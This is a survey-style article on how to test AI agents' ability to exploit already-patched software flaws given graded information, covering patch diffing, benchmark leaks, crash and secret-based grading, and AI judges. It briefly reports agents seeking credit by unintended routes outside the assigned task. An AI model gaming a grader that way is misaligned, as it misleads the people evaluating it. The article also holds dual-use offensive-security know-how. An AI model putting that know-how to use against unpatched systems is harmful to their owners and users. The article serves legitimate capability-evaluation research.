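# Testing AI exploitation of known vulnerabilities with graded information: advisory, source diff, regression test and crash input

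## What a security fix reveals and what these tests measure

An n-day vulnerability, which some papers call a 1-day, is a software flaw that is already public, usually because the vendor has released a fix. It remains on every system whose owner has not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation on the systems that need it. During this gap, an attacker can study the fix and attack systems that lack it.

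Researchers use n-days to measure how well AI agents can attack software. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, sometimes for hours. In some tests, researchers vary how much information the agent gets about the flaw, from a short public notice to an input that crashes the program, and compare its success at each level. Interpreting this comparison requires knowing what a fix reveals about the flaw.

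### Why publishing a fix helps attackers

Finding an unknown flaw means searching a whole program, which may run to millions of lines. A fix often changes only a few lines, and anyone with both versions can compare them to find those lines. Security researchers call this patch diffing. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the patch as a roadmap to the bug. But some comparisons turn up far more changes. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 test cases built from real flaws in open-source projects, and the median fix changed 1,003 lines across 30.5 files, presumably because the new version included many other changes.

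Defenders read patches too, and sometimes have little other information about a flaw. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) gives a first-hand account from a team that wrote detection rules for a product that blocks network attacks. When the discoverers of the flaw that led to the Blaster worm withheld the details, the team compared Microsoft's patch with the old version, built its own crash input and wrote the rules from that. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that reproducing an n-day also helps a defender work out which versions are vulnerable and which fixes to install first. A vendor that hid everything about its fixes would therefore hurt some of the people it meant to protect.

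The patch gap can last weeks or months, depending heavily on the software. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between a public fix and the release containing it was 19 days. Firefox then updates itself, which puts it near the best case. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced fixes from the Linux kernel, which Android is built on, to Google's Pixel phones and found a median delay of 181 days. That figure comes from only eight pairs of flaw and phone model and leaves out pairs still waiting for a fix when the study ended, so the typical delay is probably longer. Among organisations at large, a Moody's report of October 2026 put the median time to patch at 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The Firefox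 and Pixel figures are not directly comparable with Moody's because they count only the time until the fixed version was released, whether or not anyone had installed it.

Attackers used to need much of that time. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix in 2017, and in a 2020 analysis of 25 n-days that Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Agents are much faster when they succeed. Shehada and Qian started from public Linux fixes for 152 candidate flaws, and their agents produced working Android exploits for 17 of them, taking a median of 14.3 hours. Criminals are also using AI this way. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts described a system they had found on an exposed server (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). It compared popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for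 the likely flaw and ran it with no human involved. The analysts thought n-days might suit language models better than zero-days do, because the material to study is finite.

### What a fix leaves behind, and when

A fix to an open-source program begins as a commit, a recorded change to the code with a short message from the developer. The project later builds a release that includes it. At some point a public advisory appears, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared international catalogue. Closed-source vendors keep the commit private and ship only the finished program.

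| Material | What it contains | Who can usually see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The component, the type of flaw and its severity | Everyone; on release day for Windows, often weeks after the commit for open-source software |
| Commit message | The developer's brief note on the change | Everyone, once an open-source commit is public; otherwise only the vendor |
| Source diff | The lines of source code that the fix added, removed or changed | The same people at the same time as the commit message |
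| Compiled update | The fixed program as machine code, which lacks the original names and comments | Every customer, on release day |
| Regression test | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | Everyone, if the public commit includes one; many do not |
| Crash input | An input that triggers the flaw | The person who reported the flaw and the vendor; the public late or never |

In open-source software, the fix usually becomes public before the advisory, even though the advisory contains the least information. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with fixes retrievable from GitHub and found that 97.1% of the fixes were public before the CVE entry. The median lead was 18 days and the mean was 147, so a minority of fixes must be public for a very long time before anyone announces what they are for. These figures cover only open-source projects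 that link their fixes, a small part of the roughly 360,000 entries in the CVE catalogue. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found a similar pattern in 10,532 advisories with a known patch date, where GitHub's review came before the first patched release in only 4.3% of cases. Between the release and the review, many users have a fix available but no alert telling them to install it.

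Sometimes a public bug report reveals the flaw even earlier. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 98.7% of the bug reports cited in CVE entries predate the disclosure, by a median of 13 days. Some flaws may get no advisory. Of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian exploited, only three appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study.

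Microsoft, by contrast, publishes the patched Windows files together with a short advisory for each flaw on the second Tuesday of each month. Outsiders never see the source, so an attacker must reconstruct everything else from the advisory and the compiled files.

The last two materials in the table are the scarcest. Tran and colleagues found no test files in 70.2% of the fixes they examined, though the figure is approximate because they looked for "test" in the file paths. Some vendors also hold tests back. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keeps the reporter's crash input in a restricted ticket. Google's KernelCTF, which pays researchers for demonstrated attacks on the Linux kernel, publishes write-ups and exploit code for many cases, but only after a grace period.

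An agent given only an advisory knows less than most real attackers, who could also download the update, and an agent given the crash input usually knows more than they do. The information levels therefore don't track what attackers learn over time, but they are useful for measurement even when no attacker has exactly the information a level provides.

### From a fix to a crash to an exploit

Turning a published fix into an attack takes several kinds of work. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example that helps to separate them. A program reads a number, adds 2 if it is even and 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that much memory. If the number is near the 32-bit maximum, the sum no longer fits in 32 bits and wraps round to almost zero, so the program sets aside far less memory than it goes on to use. The fix adds one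 line that checks that the sum is larger than the number the program read.

Localization is finding the code that contains the flaw, in this case the addition. Root-cause analysis is working out why that code is wrong and which conditions trigger the flaw. Here the sum wraps for exactly three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs, so finding one by random guessing would take over a billion tries on average. Someone who has read the fix doesn't need to guess, because any number that fails the new check triggers the old flaw. The fix therefore reveals the location and most of the root cause.

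A security fix reveals much less about exploit engineering, the work of turning a flaw that one can trigger into something useful to an attacker. A crash input, which many papers call a proof of concept (PoC), triggers the flaw but may do nothing worse than stop the program. An exploit uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's code or reading a protected file. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, the strongest agent produced a valid crash input for 88 of the 100 flaws and an exploit for 20. Another agent produced 64 crash inputs and no exploits. Some of those flaws may not be exploitable by anyone, so the whole difference can't be attributed to a lack of skill, but a crash score is still a poor measure of an agent's ability to write exploits.

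A program that misuses memory does not always crash. It may read a few bytes past the end of the space it was given and carry on with wrong data and no outward sign. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program to catch this. When the program touches memory that it should not, the checks stop it and report the kind of misuse and where in the code it happened. Pu and colleagues switched on the Linux kernel's sanitizer so that memory corruption would show up as soon as an agent triggered it.

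That report helps the agent for the same reason it helps whoever judges the test. Wijayadi and colleagues removed the sanitizer from the programs the agent could examine and kept separate builds for scoring. Xiao and colleagues gave the agent sanitizer builds in their Firefox test. Two tests that both provide the patch can therefore still differ a good deal in how much they help the agent.

### The 2008 study

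The question of how much a patch reveals predates language models. Brumley and colleagues asked whether a computer could turn a patch into an attack without a human analyst. Their method took only two compiled versions of a program, one from before the fix and one from after, with no source code or description of the flaw.

The method rested on the observation behind the small example: developers often fix a flaw by adding a missing check. An existing comparison tool listed the checks that were new in the patched version. For each one, the researchers' software built a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it, and a solver searched for an input that satisfied the formula. The last step was to run that input on the old program and see whether anything went wrong. In their notation P is the old program, P′ is the patched one, and φ is a rule that labels a run safe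 or unsafe. The goal is an input x for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

Current tests still use this condition. In the form "crashes the vulnerable build and not the fixed one" it is the differential crash test.

The method worked for all five Microsoft programs the researchers tried, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. For three of the five, they knew of no public exploit. But they defined "exploit" broadly, as any input that breaks the rule φ. The first results were three crashes, one frozen system and one disclosure of protected files, so four of the five would now be called crash inputs. The researchers later took control of the program in the three crash cases, though only after repeated launches. They left aiming for a chosen kind of attack to future work. They also excluded flaws that a developer fixes without adding a check, and a fix could defeat the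 method if an input had to fail several checks together.

Errata Security criticized the study for automating too little of the work. Its post divides that work into five steps: find the differences, find what makes the changed code fail, get an input to that code from outside the program, gain control, and adapt the result to other versions of the target. It argues that the study automated only the second step, which takes a human expert the least time. That is a little harsh, since software also did the first. The criticism is stronger for the third step, the hardest in the post author's experience. Several of the successful runs began from a recording of the program handling an ordinary web page, request or image that the researchers had chosen, and for at least one flaw they chose a page that already called the vulnerable function. The starting material therefore contained part of the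 answer, which a success rate alone would not show.

### Varying the information

Brumley and colleagues asked whether an attack was possible with a fixed set of information. A graded test varies the information while keeping the flaw and the agent the same. The agent starts with only the advisory, then also gets the source diff, and at further levels gets the regression test or a crash input. If it succeeds much more often once it has the diff, the obvious explanation is that it couldn't find the flaw from the advisory alone. If it still fails with a working crash input, its weakness appears to be in exploit engineering.

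Wijayadi and colleagues ran one comparison of this kind. For each of 20 flaws, they gave an agent the vulnerable program, either alone or with the patched version. With the patched version, the agent produced crash inputs for 18 flaws instead of 11, and exploits for five instead of two. The patched version could have helped the agent locate the flaw by showing where the code changed. It also let the agent run its attempts on both versions and discard any that crashed both in the same way, which helps with checking an answer but has little to do with finding the flaw. The totals don't separate these two effects, so they don't measure localization alone, and three extra exploits among 20 flaws is a small difference.

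Every comparison between information levels has some version of this problem, because adding a material changes what the agent knows and often what it can check or skip. When does a change in success show that the agent has or lacks a particular skill?

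## Choosing cases and dividing each fix into information levels

Preparation starts with choosing the flaws, before deciding what the agent will see, because a poor choice can undermine the comparison between information levels. If the model has already memorized a fix, withholding the source diff doesn't remove that information. If a flaw can't be exploited, every agent fails at every level, and the case can't distinguish a skilled agent from an unskilled one.

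### Fixes the model has not seen

Language models train on public code, which includes security fixes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, measured how closely agents reproduce those fixes when asked to repair known flaws. They gave three agents 300 repair tasks from the SEC-bench benchmark and compared each result with the developers' own fix. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the wording of the changed lines with the structure of the code around them. They counted a fix as memorized if it scored above 0.75, and on average 25% of the agents' fixes did. When the same models had no tools and saw only the vulnerable code, the figure was 11%.

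A high score is evidence of memorization but not proof. Many fixes are a single bounds check, which two competent programmers could easily write in almost the same way. The agents could also read more code and run the program, so part of the rise from 11% to 25% may be better repair work. Shen and colleagues suspect instead that the extra context helps a model recall the old fix. When they moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code, the memorized share fell to nearly zero. That fits their explanation, although the flaws in the new tasks were also harder to locate and needed differently written fixes.

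An agent that has memorized the fix effectively has the source diff at every level of a graded test. This raises its advisory-only score and shrinks the gain from adding the diff, so the tester concludes that the agent is good at locating the vulnerable code when it may only be recalling the fix.

The simplest way to avoid testing a model on fixes it has already seen is to use fixes published after its training data ends. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents must produce crash inputs for 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, compared four models on flaws disclosed before and after their training cutoffs. Three did about equally well on both. GPT-4.1's success rate dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This is weak reassurance, because a sample of 142 later flaws with only eight successes could easily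 miss a real drop. CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, so a model trained on more recent data may have seen every fix in the benchmark.

A tester who compares several models has to use the latest of their cutoffs, which may leave very few cases. Testers can instead alter old flaws or make new ones. Shen and colleagues reversed each developer's fix to recover the faulty code, put it into the newest compatible version of the project, then renamed variables and restructured nearby code. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, inserted new flaws into real projects and kept 150 of their 250 tasks private. Their checks also reject the project's original public fix, so an agent can't pass by pasting it from memory.

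Both of these benchmarks test repair. To use an altered flaw in an exploitation test, the tester would have to produce a new advisory, diff and crash input, and establish again whether the flaw is exploitable. That is a lot of work per case, so recent real fixes are probably the better choice where there are enough of them.

### Flaws that reproduce and have a known exploit

Old software is often hard to rebuild. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that 32 of 150 sampled flaws could not be reproduced even after extra effort. In 22 of those cases the researchers couldn't set up the environment the flaw needed, and in eight the public report left out necessary details.

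Automation helps build test cases in large numbers but introduces errors. *CVE-Factory* (2026) presents a system that builds test cases from CVE entries. The system reported success on 499 of 554 entries, but 187 of the 499 failed manual checks. In 94 of those failures, it had built a mock-up instead of the real vulnerable software. In some of the others, the environment contained the fix where an agent could find it.

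A crash on the vulnerable build doesn't prove that the input triggers the intended flaw. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined cases from AI systems that reproduce flaws automatically, and ran five of them on the patched software as well. Four still produced the supposed sign of the flaw. One of these, for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, misused a library function in a way that crashes any version. The five were not a random sample, so they don't give a general error rate, but the result is a good reason to run each crash input on both builds before admitting a case. Some flaws also depend on timing and cause a crash only occasionally, so *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) ran each crash input ten times.

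The fix needs the same scrutiny, because it will become the source diff. Shen and colleagues read the developers' fixes by hand and discarded cases where the fix didn't remove the root cause. Many fixes also included unrelated changes, which they trimmed. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes when agents' crash inputs still crashed the supposedly fixed programs. They replaced each fix with the first version that fully removed the flaw.

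Trimming the diff makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker also has to sort through unrelated changes. CyberGym traces each fix to a single commit, and its median fix changes seven lines in one file, compared with about a thousand lines in CyberBinGym. Two tests can therefore both give the agent the diff but leave it very different amounts of code to search, so testers should report diff sizes along with scores.

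If the goal is an exploit, the tester also needs to know that one is possible. The best evidence is an attack that someone has already demonstrated, as in the KernelCTF cases. Wijayadi and colleagues instead relied on their own results, separately analyzing the 22 flaws that at least one of their three agents had exploited. OpenAI's Codex exploited 20 of the 22, Claude six and Kimi none, though Kimi produced a crash on 17. Since all 22 were exploitable, an agent's failure on one can't be explained by the task being impossible. But because the agents' own successes defined the set, it leaves out any flaw that was exploitable but too hard for all three, and it favors Codex, which supplied most of the successes.

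Exploitability also depends on how the target is set up, including which defences are switched on. An exploit that works on one configuration does not show that the flaw is exploitable on another, so the tester has to choose the configuration first and keep it the same at every information level. Flaws with no known exploit can stay in the test to measure crashes, but they should not count in the denominator of an exploit score.

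### Removing leaks

After choosing the cases, the tester separates the materials for each one and makes sure the agent cannot reach anything its level withholds. The most obvious leak is the version history. Git, the usual tool for storing source code, keeps a project's history, so a copy downloaded today also contains versions later than the vulnerable one, including the fix. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.45% of the tasks when it could access later versions and 50.58% after the researchers removed them.

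The remedy is to provide a snapshot with no history, or a repository with a single commit. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a flaw is exploitable, uses snapshots. Deleting the labels that point to later versions isn't enough, because Git keeps the underlying commits until someone purges them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes the useful check of replaying the exact steps by which an agent once reached the answer, after repairing a benchmark. It also notes that a failed replay shows only that one route is closed.

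Web access is a bigger problem for n-days than for most tests because the advisory and the fix are public. *VEX-Bench* can allow web access because its answers come from experts who never put them online. Le and colleagues saw agents search for a bug report's number and copy the published fix word for word. Shen and colleagues turned off all search and browsing tools, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents contact only the model itself. Even offline, a CVE number in the advisory might help a model recall the case. CyberGym's descriptions leave out bug numbers and references to commits.

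A snapshot from just before the fix won't contain the regression test, but it may well contain valid sample files. In one CyberGym run, the agent found a sample image among the project's tests and studied it to learn the file format before building its crash input. Attackers have those samples too, so removing them would make the test less realistic. The tester should supply the same samples at every level, hold back only what arrived with the fix, and search any stored test inputs for the crash input itself.

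Debug symbols are records in a compiled program that connect the machine code to function names and source lines. They add little if the agent has the source code, but they restore much of what compilation removed if it has only the compiled program. An agent can also receive a sanitizer report at an information level that doesn't supply one, because CyberGym returns the program's output after every attempt. Stripping the sanitizer from the agent's copy, as in CyberBinGym, avoids this.

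Build instructions and the form of the crash input also need to stay constant. Le and colleagues found that telling an agent how to build and test a C or C++ project raised its success at stopping a known crash by about 20%. Agents also did better when the crash input was a short source program rather than a raw file, because the program showed which function it called and what should happen. If a tester adds build instructions only at the diff level, or changes the form of the crash input between cases, some of the measured gain will come from those changes.

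### What each material reveals

Once the leaks are closed, the levels differ only in what their materials contain. In this table, "trigger" means the conditions or input that set off the flaw.

| Material | Location | Cause | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The component, sometimes the function | The type of flaw | Little or nothing |
| Source diff | The changed lines, along with any unrelated changes | Often clear from the new code | Often the condition, but no working input |
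| Compiled update | The changed machine code, without names | Recoverable with more work | The condition, after that work |
| Regression test | The feature or function that it exercises | The behaviour that the developers now expect | Often a complete or nearly complete input |
| Sanitizer report | Where the program misused memory, which may be far from the flaw | The kind of misuse, but not the reason for it | The path to the crash, but not the input |
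| Crash input | Nothing until the agent runs it | Nothing until the agent runs it | A complete input |

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a program decodes images stored as a series of blocks, and each block starts with a number giving its length. One kind of block holds the colour palette. The decoder reserves 768 bytes for the palette and then copies in the whole block without checking that it fits. The fix adds two lines before the copy:

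```
+ if (length > 768)
+     return ERROR_BAD_PALETTE;
  copy(palette, data, length);
```

The advisory reads "Memory corruption in the image decoder. Severity: high." An agent then knows which part of the program to search and roughly what kind of mistake to look for. If the decoder handles 30 kinds of block, the agent has 30 places to check, and some may contain suspicious code unrelated to this flaw.

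With the source diff, the agent no longer has to search for the flaw. It can see that the palette code lacked a length check and that any length above 768 violates the new rule. It still has to produce a file that the decoder will accept until it reaches the palette code, with a valid header and any blocks that must come first. This takes minutes in a simple format but could be most of the work in a complicated one.

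The regression test might build a small image with a 769-byte palette and check that the decoder returns the new error. That gives the agent the file structure it was missing, but the file may not crash the old version, because a one-byte overflow can go unnoticed without a sanitizer. The developers wrote the test only to confirm that the new version rejects the file.

A sanitizer report for this flaw would name the palette function and describe a write past the end of a 768-byte area. It would point to the faulty code only because the bad copy and the missing check are in the same place. If one function accepted the length and another used it much later, the report could name the second function even though the mistake was in the first. Shen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 92 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks, where the developers' fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report.

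An agent given the crash input could pass a test that only checks for a crash by submitting that input unchanged, so at this level only an exploit can count as success. None of the materials shows what an attacker could gain from the flaw, so the agent has to work that out at every level.

Extra information can also make the task harder. *AXE* (2026) describes an agent that tries to confirm reported flaws by exploiting them, and analyzes 25 failures. In 15 of them the agent misunderstood what the flaw allowed, and a misleading label or description contributed to four of those misunderstandings. For example, the agent might assume that a flaw only let it read files when it also allowed creating or deleting them. If the invented advisory had said "the decoder may stop responding", an agent might have stopped at a crash. A tester should therefore check that the advisory agrees with the fix.

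### CyberGym's four levels

CyberGym is the best-known test with graded information. The success rates below are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 running in the OpenHands agent framework, and are now of historical interest. Success means passing the differential crash test.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| 1 | Level 0 plus a text description of the flaw | 9.4% |
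| 2 | Level 1 plus the program's output when the known crash input ran, including the crash stack trace | 13.1% |
| 3 | Level 2 plus the source diff and the complete source code of the fixed version | 17.1% |

The stack trace lists the functions that were active when the program crashed, with their files and line numbers. Levels 2 and 3 do not include the crash input itself. Wang and colleagues ran only GPT-4.1 at all four levels. They tested the other models at level 1, where GPT-5 had the best result, 22.0% on a subset of 300 flaws. Later models score far higher at level 1.

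The steps between these levels are less clean than they look in the table. At level 0, the agent isn't told which flaw the test is about and gets no credit for finding a different real one, so the rise from 3.5% to 9.4% partly reflects knowing what to look for. The benchmark's first version, which Wang, Shi and colleagues published as *CyberGym* in 2025, also counted crashes in the fixed version of the software as successes. By that measure, GPT-4.1 did slightly better at level 0 than with a description, presumably because it was free to explore.

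The level 1 text is also more informative than many advisories. A language model produced it by rewording the developer's commit message, and the researchers removed cases whose message was too vague. They rejected messages such as "Fix illegal memory access", though a vendor's advisory may contain little more than that. In one published example, the description names the vulnerable function and the exact length check that is missing, which is close to what the diff reveals in the invented decoder. Level 1 scores therefore probably overstate what the same agent could do with a terse vendor notice.

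Wang and colleagues chose to add the crash trace at level 2 of CyberGym, before the diff at level 3, because an earlier survey had found that people consider the exact location of the vulnerable code a necessary part of a bug report. An attacker studying an open-source fix usually has the diff but no crash trace, and CyberGym has no level for that situation.

Few other benchmarks vary the information agents receive. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare eight benchmarks that test repair, and only ZeroDayBench gives agents different amounts of information about the same kind of task. It has five information levels and 22 tasks, with flaws inserted into real projects. Its levels don't correspond to CyberGym's, because agents must repair the flaw in ZeroDayBench and build an input that triggers it in CyberGym. Providing the developers' diff in a repair test would give away the answer. An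 agent can also repair a flaw without ever triggering it. In either benchmark, a low score with little information may mean that the agent could not find the flaw. A low score with full information suggests a weakness in repair in ZeroDayBench and in building a crash input in CyberGym.

### Cumulative levels and independent materials

CyberGym's design is cumulative, meaning that each level keeps everything from the level before and adds something. This is cheap and easy to explain. But the gain at each step depends on what the agent already had. Write S for the success rate with a given set of materials. The value of the diff to an agent that has only the description is

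S(description + diff) − S(description),

while CyberGym measured something closer to

S(description + trace + diff) − S(description + trace).

The second difference was 4.0 percentage points. The first could be much larger, because the trace may have already shown the agent where the flaw was, leaving less for the diff to add. The gains of 3.7 points for the trace and 4.0 for the diff therefore don't show that the two are about equally useful. Level 3 also includes the whole fixed source code, so the 4.0 points can't be attributed to the diff alone.

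The alternative is to include or withhold each material independently. Four optional materials give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, compared with five cumulative levels. Testing all 16 shows which materials overlap and which help only in combination, but it requires more than three times as many runs. A tester with a limited budget could run only the combinations that answer a specific question. ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing, has configurable materials that would suit this approach.

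*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tested its system, CVE-GENIE, on 15 flaws. The system reproduced nine from the CVE description alone, 11 from the description and the fix, and ten from the description, the advisory and any available crash input. This compares the two additions more fairly than a cumulative test would, because each was added to the description separately. But differences of one or two flaws are far too small to show which addition helps more.

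Which hint helps most can also depend on the type of task. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks with three levels of hints. For attacks on web applications, revealing the vulnerable addresses raised the average success rate by about 12 points, and the next hint added only about three. For tasks that began after an initial break-in, a map of the network added nothing, and hints about the specific flaws added about 13 points. An average over both kinds of task would have hidden this difference. An n-day test that mixes, say, image decoders with operating system kernels could have the same problem, so it makes sense to choose enough cases of each kind to report them separately.

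### Fresh runs or hints after failure

The tester can start a new run for each level or keep one run going and release another hint each time the agent fails. Releasing hints takes less compute and resembles how a person might help a stuck colleague, but it mixes the effect of the hint with the effect of more time. The agent also keeps its notes and half-finished attempts, which may help it, along with any wrong ideas.

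An agent whose first attempt fails may still succeed with extra time alone. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) examined 175 runs in which the first submitted attempt failed, and in 55 of them (31.4%) the agent succeeded later in the same run. A tester who released the diff after every first failure would have credited it with many successes that would have happened without it. From the third attempt onward, the chance of success settled at around 3% per attempt. A hint released at that stage would be easier to evaluate, although stronger models may keep improving for longer than those in the study.

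The scores from the two designs also measure different things. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 cases with the advisory and then, after receiving the diff, solves 15 of the remaining 60. Its success rate after receiving the diff is 25%, and its total is 55%. Neither figure estimates how often it would succeed with both materials from the start, because the 25% covers only cases it had already failed and the 55% includes the benefit of a second period of work.

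Fresh runs avoid these problems and are better for comparing levels. They require the tester to clear the agent's files and memory between runs and to give every run the same budget. If fresh runs are too expensive and the tester uses released hints instead, some failed runs should get the same extra time without a hint. The difference between the two groups is then a reasonable estimate of the hint's effect.

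Choosing cases adaptively can also save runs. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's earlier results to decide which repair tasks would be most informative next, much as some computerized exams do. It reached its target precision with up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler methods needed. A graded exploitation test could use the same approach if it ran each selected case at every level. Otherwise the agent might face easier flaws at one level than at another, and the tester could not separate the effect of the information from the difficulty of the cases.

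## Checking whether a run succeeded

The tester also has to decide what the agent must produce to pass. Checks range from accepting any crash to requiring an exploit that demonstrably uses the intended flaw, so the same run can pass one check and fail another. With a weak check, comparing information levels may partly measure how often agents crash the program by accident.

### Crashes

The weakest check is whether the program crashed. It accepts a crash from any cause, including an unrelated flaw or a lack of memory. It also rejects agents that trigger a flaw with no visible effect. This second problem matters for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8 compiles parts of a web page's code while the page is running, and a flaw in that compiler can make it produce wrong machine code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) found that such flaws rarely crash the engine or set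 off a sanitizer, though an agent in its test exploited a few of them.

The differential crash test requires a crash on the vulnerable build and none on the fixed one, which rules out crashes that occur on both. But it shows only that some difference between the builds stopped the crash. Suppose the update to the invented image decoder also fixes a similar mistake in the code for text comments. An image with an overlong comment would crash only the old version and pass the test, even though the agent never found the palette flaw. An update can also stop a crash without repairing anything, for example by dropping support for an old file format.

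The test sometimes rejects correct answers too. If the fix is incomplete, an input that triggers the intended flaw may still crash the fixed build, as happened with some of CyberGym's fixes. The fixed program may also handle the bad input correctly and then run into a second, unrepaired flaw.

Testers can avoid wrongly accepting many runs by building their own fixed version from the vulnerable code plus only the fix under test. The overlong comment, which triggers a different flaw, would still crash that build and so fail the test. SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in the V8 and Firefox JavaScript engines, uses three builds: the vulnerable version, one with the target fix, and the latest version. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the benchmark's public grader could not accurately trace crashes to the code that caused them. OpenAI added a second agent, which reviewed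 each run and checked whether repairing the target files stopped the crash.

### When the agent has the fixed build

The tester needs a fixed build for the differential test, but the agent doesn't have to receive it. An agent that receives the fixed build can use it to locate the change and check its own attempts, as in the CyberBinGym comparison. An agent given an advisory and a fixed build is therefore working with the advisory and the compiled update, regardless of how the tester labels that level.

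Withholding the fixed build matters less once the agent has the source diff. If it also has the source code and working build tools, it can compile the fixed version itself. Providing a fixed build distorts the results most at the advisory-only level, where it raises the baseline and makes the diff look less useful than it is.

The grader's replies also give the agent information. An agent that can submit unlimited inputs and learn each time whether it passed can use the grader as a partial substitute for the fixed build. ExploitBench allows unlimited submissions, and although its grader returns only a list of the outcomes achieved, the agent still learns whether a crash was specific to the vulnerable build. For a strict advisory-only level, it would be safer to allow one final submission, or a small fixed number, and to apply the same rule at every other level.

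### Secrets and the intended flaw

A crash can't show that an exploit works, so the usual check is to put a secret where the agent has no legitimate way to read it, then ask the agent to return it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) does this for 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each target generates a new secret, and reading it requires running code with privileges the agent should not have. A correct answer is strong evidence of a real exploit, because the agent is very unlikely to guess the secret and can't have memorized it in training.

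The check gives no credit to an agent that gains control over part of a program's memory but never runs its own code, a limitation that Wang, Schiller and colleagues acknowledge. It also accepts the secret however the agent obtained it. Old software often contains several flaws, and some may be easier to exploit than the one the tester chose. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. When agents used a different flaw, they had usually found a more useful one nearby while studying the intended one. More rarely, they decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched elsewhere.

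If an agent exploits a different flaw from the one being tested, the run spoils the comparison between information levels, because the advisory and the diff describe a flaw that the agent didn't use. Finding another flaw is still a skill, and arguably a more worrying one than exploiting the known flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes agents seeking credit by unintended routes outside the assigned task, so testers also need to protect the check itself from the agent.

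ExploitGym therefore also reviews each run that retrieves the secret. An AI agent acting as judge reads the exploit, the original crash input, the description of the flaw and the full record of the run, then decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The benchmark has two such judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6.

To validate the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 successful runs and then settled their disagreements. They dropped one run that both had marked as unsure. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 used the intended flaw and 28 did not. The GPT-5.5 judge matched all 58 labels and the Claude judge matched 56. In both mismatches, the Claude judge counted an exploit of an unrelated flaw as a use of the intended one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and 0.93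 for Claude.

These are good results from a small sample. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of unrelated exploits would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no such error in 28 runs. The judges' later disagreements also point to errors that the validation missed. They agreed on 294 of the 313 runs they scored, and people decided the other 19. In roughly half of these, the GPT-5.5 judge accepted the exploit and the Claude judge rejected it. One of them must have been wrong each time, although in the validation GPT-5.5 never accepted an unrelated exploit and Claude never rejected an intended one.

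Only the Claude judge reviewed Anthropic's runs, including those of its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. That judge accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the validation. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 credited successes would be mistakes. Removing them wouldn't change the model's rank, but a second judge might have caught them.

A more mechanical check is to rerun the finished exploit on a build that differs from the vulnerable one only by the target fix. If the exploit still works, it didn't need the intended flaw. If it fails, that doesn't confirm it used the flaw, because exploits often depend on memory layout, which rebuilding the program can change.

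### Scoring the location and the cause

Even an exploit of the right flaw is only indirect evidence that the agent located and understood it. An agent given the decoder's regression test might enlarge the palette until the old version crashed, without knowing which check was missing. Another might explain the missing check correctly but fail to build a valid image. If runs are scored only by whether the decoder crashes, the first agent passes and the second fails, even though the second analyzed the root cause better.

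The direct solution is to ask for an answer and score it separately. For the decoder, a full answer would give four things:

- **File:** the source file that contains the palette code.
- **Function:** the one that copies the palette.
- **Violated condition:** the palette block must not be longer than 768 bytes.
- **Trigger:** an image that reaches the copy with a longer palette block.

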